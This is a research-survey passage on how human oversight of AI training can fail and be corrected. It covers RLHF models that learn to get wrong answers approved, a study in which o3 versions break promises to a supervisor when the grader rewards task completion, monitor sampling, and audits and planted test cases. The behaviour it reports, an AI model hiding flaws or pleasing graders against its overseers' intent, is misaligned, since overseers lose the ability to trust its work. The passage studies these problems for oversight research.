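The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models from 2023, one to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories they used two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and the other from general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple checks that people tend to write.

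The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
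| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming experiment, the trained model resembled the hypothetical agent that learned to hide its flaws. Before training, its incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluator wrote. The programs also became harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models improved at the task, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

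The story results are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models were never given the stories. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

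Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

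Given the critique, the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. But one of the flaws it found, that the judge can't see what makes an answer right, is common in oversight. A reviewer who approves a change without reading the files it affects is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

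### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on those answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.

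A new group of 50 people first judged sets of faces without the program and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, seeing the program's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of these trials and 61% in the last. Another group saw answers from people instead of the program and did not become more biased.

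The program magnified the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When the researchers trained it on nearly perfect answers with a three-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time, because nothing else in the data helped it predict the answers. Noise alone doesn't entrench a careful reviewer's bias, but here it determined how much a small bias grew in training. If an AI learns from the verdicts of inconsistent overseers, it may pick up their shared bias more readily than their judgement.

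An accurate AI had the opposite effect in another experiment. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working with each of three simple algorithms in turn. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and one that guessed too high pushed their estimates up by about two points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally strong by the researchers' measures. Overseers may also fail to notice when an AI is changing their standards.

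The participants judged faces and dots rather than an AI's decisions, and they saw the AI's answers instead of outcomes. The face experiment shows that a bias can grow as it passes through an AI, but the researchers did not retrain the AI on the second group's answers.

### Learning what the grader wants

An AI can also learn to work out what will earn a good grade, which is a more general skill than any particular way of hiding mistakes. This is hard to detect, because an AI that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, before any safety training.

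The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded something different from what OpenAI's leadership wanted. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise.

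| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In tests of coding style, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or the law, while their choices among those three changed much less. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

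The late version looks very honest in the right-hand column. An overseer who saw only such cases would see the AI keep its promises many times, but seeing more cases like these would not reveal how the AI would behave if it thought the grader wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues used an automated grader during training, so they did not measure whether models learn to please a human overseer in the same way.

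### Ratings that wait for the consequences

Outcomes can also improve training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the harm comes from asking for ratings too early. Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the assistant can make that prediction too optimistic. Waiting until they have used the product removes the need to predict.

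The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the consequences were known. Another AI model simulated both the raters and the consequences. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people, whose task was to buy a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature and up to 1 if it had the feature at a good price. Buying nothing scored 0.

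| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the result was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at ratings given right after the chat could not have told the two assistants apart. The result is good evidence that information about consequences can correct a training signal, although the people only imagined owning the products and the training used no human raters.

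The outcome was also unusually informative, because it showed whether the product had the required feature, and the assistant could not change that. But a coding agent can affect whether its work seems to succeed. In the coding example, a rater who waited a month before judging a change would still see 80% of unsound changes succeed, and 93% once the agent had learned to hide flaws in its work. Raters may also give too much weight to luck, as people do when they judge other decisions by their results.

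### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

Developers can instead reward each step an AI takes, for example by grading every line of working in a maths problem, not just the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates models that score outcomes as the hardest to game, because they rely on checked answers. It also says that grading steps requires expensive human labels or complicated automation. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that outcome rewards are reliable only if the checker is trustworthy, and that they don't directly show which steps helped. Models that grade steps can be biased and badly calibrated.

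An AI can game step rewards too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones learned to repeat identical critiques. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) says that a model rewarded only for outcomes can succeed through shortcuts, such as memorised patterns. It says that rewarding individual steps makes reasoning more faithful but can also make the working needlessly long. The choice between outcome and step rewards may matter less than it seems, since *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained only on outcomes also got better at checking individual steps, though how steadily they improved depended on the model.

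*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training on step rewards leads to the best outcomes only if, in every situation, each action with the highest total step reward also leads to the best outcome. If a reviewer always gives a coding agent more credit for carrying on than for stopping to ask a question, this condition fails wherever asking would have led to a better outcome.

Most of this research concerns problems with checkable answers, such as maths, where an outcome reward is close to ground truth. The good reputation of outcome rewards may therefore not apply when a reviewer sees only whether a change crashed.

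*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method for when the overseer can't trust the outcome. Training rewards the AI for steps the overseer expects to be useful, not for what those steps later achieve, so the AI gains nothing when a trick the overseer doesn't understand succeeds. An overseer who instead waits for the results and approves whatever worked may reward such a trick without realising it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that this protection may weaken as approval depends more on results, until the method is no different from ordinary training on outcomes.

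This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who improved training by showing raters the results. The cases differ in what the AI can influence. A shopping assistant can mislead a buyer about a screen but can't change the screen itself, so the result is more trustworthy than the buyer's expectation. An agent that can make bad code look successful has more control over the result than over a careful reviewer's opinion of the method.

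### Which links researchers have measured together

In the full loop, people judge the AI, training on those judgements changes it, the changed AI affects people's later judgements, and those judgements train it again.

| Study | What trained the AI | What happened to people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Real people's answers | A new group became more biased |
| Wen and colleagues | Models of human ratings, or two easy tests | Evaluators approved more wrong answers (disputed) |
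| Liang and colleagues | Simulated ratings | Immediate ratings misled, later ones did not |
| Shapira and colleagues | Reward models, used to select answers | Not measured |
| Højmark and colleagues | An automated grader | Not measured |

None of these studies followed the same overseers through several rounds of training or fed people's changed judgements back into the AI. Glickman and Sharot came closest, measuring the first three links together with real people. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that people trusted sycophantic AI more and preferred it. This helps connect the AI's behaviour to its next ratings, since people would presumably also rate sycophantic AI more highly.

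It is also unclear whether a bias would keep growing after the first round. With no AI involved, the first participants in the face experiment answered "more sad" 57% of the time at the start but only 52% later. That tendency to recover might limit the bias, or repeated training might outweigh the tendency.

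## Forms of feedback that correct the overseer

More outcomes of the same kind won't help an overseer who misreads them or never sees the ones that matter. The remedy depends on which part of the feedback loop has failed.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a decision before its outcome arrives | Outcome bias and hindsight bias | No known trial with overseers |
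| Audit a random sample, including rejected cases | Selective feedback and hidden failures | Simulated fraud checks |
| Plant cases with known answers | Errors too rare to learn from | Laboratory searches and airport screening |
| Keep running tables of results | Ignored or forgotten outcomes | Laboratory experiments |
| Score stated probabilities | Overconfidence | Laboratory and forecasting experiments |

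### Rating a decision before its outcome

If a reviewer writes down how sound a change looks before it goes live, luck can't affect that rating. This sets the weight on the outcome to zero in the earlier model of outcome bias, so the agent's average rating settles at the correct 70 instead of 74. The reviewer also can't later claim to have doubted exactly the changes that failed.

It matters whether overseers see the justification for a check before or after they learn its result. In a study by Brazel and colleagues, a note justifying a junior's extra checks made no difference to audit supervisors who already knew what the checks had found.

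Outcomes carry some information, so the reviewer should add a second rating after seeing the outcome. If the second ratings regularly differ from the first by more than Bayes' rule would justify, the reviewer is overreacting to outcomes, and comparing the two ratings shows by how much.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for dividing software work between people and AI, also recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. This protects against deference to the AI but may not be enough. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues recorded their judgements first and still grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers. They knew little about the topics, so they had little reason to stick to their first opinions.

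Rating first removes luck from the rating, but it can't help a reviewer who is unable to tell which changes are sound.

### Auditing rejected cases

An audit can supply the outcomes that selective feedback hides. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40 changes a week, and a computer picks 10% of them at random for experts to examine. That makes four a week, or 100 after 25 weeks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one, is

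standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true share of rejected changes that were sound and n is the number audited. For a share near one half, that is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. A 95% margin would be about twice as wide.

In the earlier example, 40% of the changes the skilled reviewer rejected were sound. If the reviewer had tossed a coin, 70% would have been. With 100 audited rejections, that difference is about six standard errors, which is easily enough to distinguish skill from coin-tossing. Doing the same with approved changes would require about 2,100 outcomes.

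The experts have to judge whether each change was sound. If the company released the 100 rejected changes and waited, about 86% of those the skilled reviewer rejected would succeed, compared with 90.5% of those the coin-tosser rejected. That gap is little more than one standard error. Releasing them would also expose customers to changes that somebody had considered dangerous.

The audit rate determines how long the answer takes:

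| Share of 40 weekly rejections audited | Audits per week | Weeks to reach ±5 points | Weeks to reach ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 100% | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |

An agent may well change within 25 weeks, so a short, intensive audit after each update could be worth more than a steady trickle.

Approved changes need auditing too, because most of the unsound ones succeed. In the example, auditing 100 approved changes would give an estimate of about 20% unsound, give or take 4 percentage points.

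Reviewers shouldn't choose the sample, because they would probably pick the cases they already doubted. AI agents don't reliably choose at random either. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested agents that were told to send a random 1% of customer requests to human review. When the requests carried no identifiers, four models sent none of 384, although about four would be expected. When the requests carried identifiers, the models sent 78 of 2,304, and every choice followed a pattern, such as a request number divisible by 100. Somebody who knew the pattern and controlled the identifiers could avoid review, a problem that an ordinary random-number generator solves.

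In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) used simulations to work out how much automation random audits can justify. In the simulations, software approved or blocked payments on its own only where audits showed its error rate was below a set limit, and analysts handled the rest. Across three sets of financial data, the software could handle 67% to 84% of cases. People still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases, because they also audited some of the automated ones. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually added to the workload.

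Deng also proves that audits of past cases guarantee nothing about current ones without an assumption about how fast the error rate can change. A clean audit of last month's agent is therefore weak evidence about this month's version unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

The simulations didn't test whether audits improve anyone's judgement. The closest evidence comes from the recruitment experiment described earlier, in which people who hired more widely in order to learn corrected their false beliefs about applicants.

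### Planting known errors

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they could work for years without learning whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the fake, and those who miss too many must take extra training. A company could also plant known flaws among an agent's changes, as long as it removed them before the changes went live.

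Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each present in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 trials that always contained a target, usually the same letter. Students found that letter more often in ordinary trials, with their success rate rising from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the letter added less often, the rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

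In another of their experiments, some students saw only one of the two letters in the planted trials, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most, which may explain the result. A reviewer whose planted flaws all involve missing input checks might likewise get better at spotting only that kind of flaw.

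Planting helped even when students didn't learn whether they had found the planted letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. If so, the benefit may fade when the planting stops.

The airport evidence is harder to assess. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted the system, but detailed performance data are classified, and those airports may have differed in other ways.

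Reviewers may also recognise which cases are tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from a European airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% looked artificially placed or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those on bags.

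Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes. If they had recognised and caught all 34 unrealistic ones in every hundred, they would have caught 54 of the other 66, or 82%. The overall figure would then modestly exaggerate how well they caught realistic fakes. This is probably a worst case, because the raters knew that every image contained a fake. Planted software flaws could be easier to recognise than these images if, for example, they all came from the same small collection.

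Planted cases also measure attention over time. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command used one planted case per person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking each reviewer's catch rate and comparing how often they overrule the AI with how often it is known to be wrong. This comparison can identify reviewers who never overrule an AI that makes mistakes, and so are not really checking its work.

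### Tables instead of single outcomes

A running table helped people learn in the experiment by Esponda and colleagues. But a table of only approved changes leaves out the rejected ones, and counting every change with no reported problem as a success repeats the reviewer's mistake.

A good table would therefore have a separate column for unknown outcomes. It would also list each failure under the week the reviewer approved the change, so that careful reviews aren't blamed for failures that earlier, quicker ones let through.

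*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their own research. The companies would randomly sample AI-written code and other work, and record whether a person had reviewed each item, what defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Comparing reviewed items with unreviewed ones would give some idea of what human review achieves. The comparison could mislead if people mostly review the riskiest work, because reviewed items might then have more defects even if the review was good.

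### Training people to state better probabilities

An overseer who states probabilities can learn how far those probabilities are from the truth. The classic test is in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and said how likely each answer was to be right. After every session, the researchers gave them a graph of their calibration, along with other scores, and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes.

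Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. But the training carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported, such as saying "70%" when they felt 80% sure. This would explain why they learned quickly and why the learning had limited transfer. A reviewer who learned to subtract ten points from their confidence while checking one agent would be too pessimistic about a better one.

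Training can also help with forecasts of real events. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to compare students.

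### Which feedback reduces overconfidence

*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) compared several kinds of feedback on the same task. Participants used five facts about a person, such as age and religious attendance, to predict whether that person supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill. Most could also look at the prediction of a statistical equation that was right about three quarters of the time, so they were in a similar position to someone working with a fairly accurate AI.

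Participants practised on 60 or 120 cases and then judged 60 more without feedback. The table shows their overconfidence (average confidence minus the share they got right) in those last 60 cases.

| Feedback during or after practice | Overconfidence without it | Overconfidence with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of each case, no equation | 15 points | 13 points |
| Outcome of each case, equation available | 12 points | 11 points |
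| Graphs of their confidence and accuracy | 7 to 8 points | 6 points |
| The same kind of graph, plus questions answered from memory | 10 points | 6 points |

Only the last difference was statistically reliable. In that experiment, participants had to recall their average confidence and accuracy and work out how far to adjust. They could check the graph again, but they couldn't continue until every answer was right. In the version with graphs alone, participants only had to say whether they had been overconfident, with the graph in view.

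The questions narrowed the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy by making them more accurate. Participants who answered the questions looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the others. They also got 68% of all cases right, compared with 64%. Average confidence was 74% in both groups. In a separate check without the equation, the questions lowered confidence by about 3.5 points and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

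Much of the overconfidence remained. After the task, participants who had answered the questions estimated that they had been right 54% of the time when they disagreed with the equation, but the true figure was about 20%. An overseer could know that they are generally overconfident and still feel sure when they overrule a better judge.

Another approach is to tell people whether they tend to guess too high or too low. Balla and Setzer tested this in *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback* (2025), in which 97 students estimated populations, river lengths and mountain heights. After 15 questions, about half the students saw the correct answers and their average percentage error, while the others saw a blank page. A student who had guessed 50% too high on average would need to cut later estimates by a third to correct for the error.

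In the next 15 questions, the average error moved in the right direction for 82% of those who got feedback and 54% of those who didn't. Accuracy improved for 65% of those with feedback and 52% of those without. That difference could be chance, but a second experiment with 61 people found a reliable difference (75% against 45%). Some students overcorrected. Even so, people did better than a formula that applied the same correction to every estimate, which improved accuracy for only 26% of the students in the main experiment. Unlike the formula, people could correct some kinds of estimate more than others, for example if they decided that they were bad at populations but good at mountains.

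A similar system could show a reviewer that the probabilities they give for database changes average 12 percentage points too high. It would need many cases, because one or two extreme errors among 15 can reverse the apparent direction of a bias.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

Adjusting stated probabilities doesn't help a reviewer find more flaws. The reviewer in the first calibration example gave 50 changes a 95% chance of being sound, and 40 of them were. Training might teach this reviewer to lower that estimate to 80%, and to lower the estimates for the other two groups from 80% to 70% and from 50% to 45%. The reviewer would then be perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score would improve from 0.207 to about 0.193. But the reviewer still couldn't tell the ten unsound changes in the first group from the 40 sound ones. The new estimates would help only with decisions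 such as whether to pay for a second review.

Stone and Opel (2000) showed this difference experimentally in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They asked 84 students to judge which of two periods a work of art came from. One group then got feedback on its calibration, another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third got neither. The table gives the results for difficult works, before and after. Discrimination is the Brier score component introduced earlier, so higher is better.

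| Training | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 19 → 11 points | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 points | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Neither | 19 → 17 points | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination, while the lecture improved discrimination without reducing overconfidence. With easier works, the lecture increased overconfidence from 4 to 11 points. Teaching reviewers about security flaws might therefore make them better at finding flaws but also too sure that they had found them all, so they would need calibration feedback as well.

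Telling people how well they discriminate doesn't seem to be enough. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, feedback on calibration improved calibration, but feedback on discrimination improved nothing. A reviewer can't learn what to look for from a low score, but can learn it from information about the task, as people did in the laboratory studies of learning from cues.

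### When the right answer is uncertain or expensive

Audits, planted cases and probability scores all depend on somebody knowing the right answer. For a business plan or a hiring decision, there may be no agreed answer even years later. Experts also make mistakes about code, as METR's test of maintainers showed.

An imperfect audit can still be useful. If experts misjudged one change in ten at random, the skilled reviewer's rejected changes would appear 42% sound instead of 40%, and the coin-tosser's 66% instead of 70%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. Shared mistakes are worse, because experts who overlook the same flaws as the reviewer will endorse the reviewer's errors, however many cases they examine.

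A reviewer who gives correct probabilities can still look badly calibrated if the cases are connected. Suppose 100 changes all depend on one supplier's server, which has a 5% chance of breaking down. The reviewer is right to give each change a 95% chance of working, but either all of them will work or none will. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue that people who get no outcome feedback should expect to be well calibrated only if they consider the events independent. They suggest that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced".

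Expert time is also scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. A sample that small can still be useful, because the precision of an audit depends on how many cases people check and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the cases were chosen at random, two weeks of reviews would provide 100, enough to estimate a share near one half with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

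Rare misbehaviour is much harder to rule out. If people checked 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.12%. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be at least 50 million, and a rate just under 0.12% could mean more than 50,000 bad transcripts a week. Anthropic's reviewers also choose their 50 from the flagged transcripts. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it can't show how many the monitors miss.
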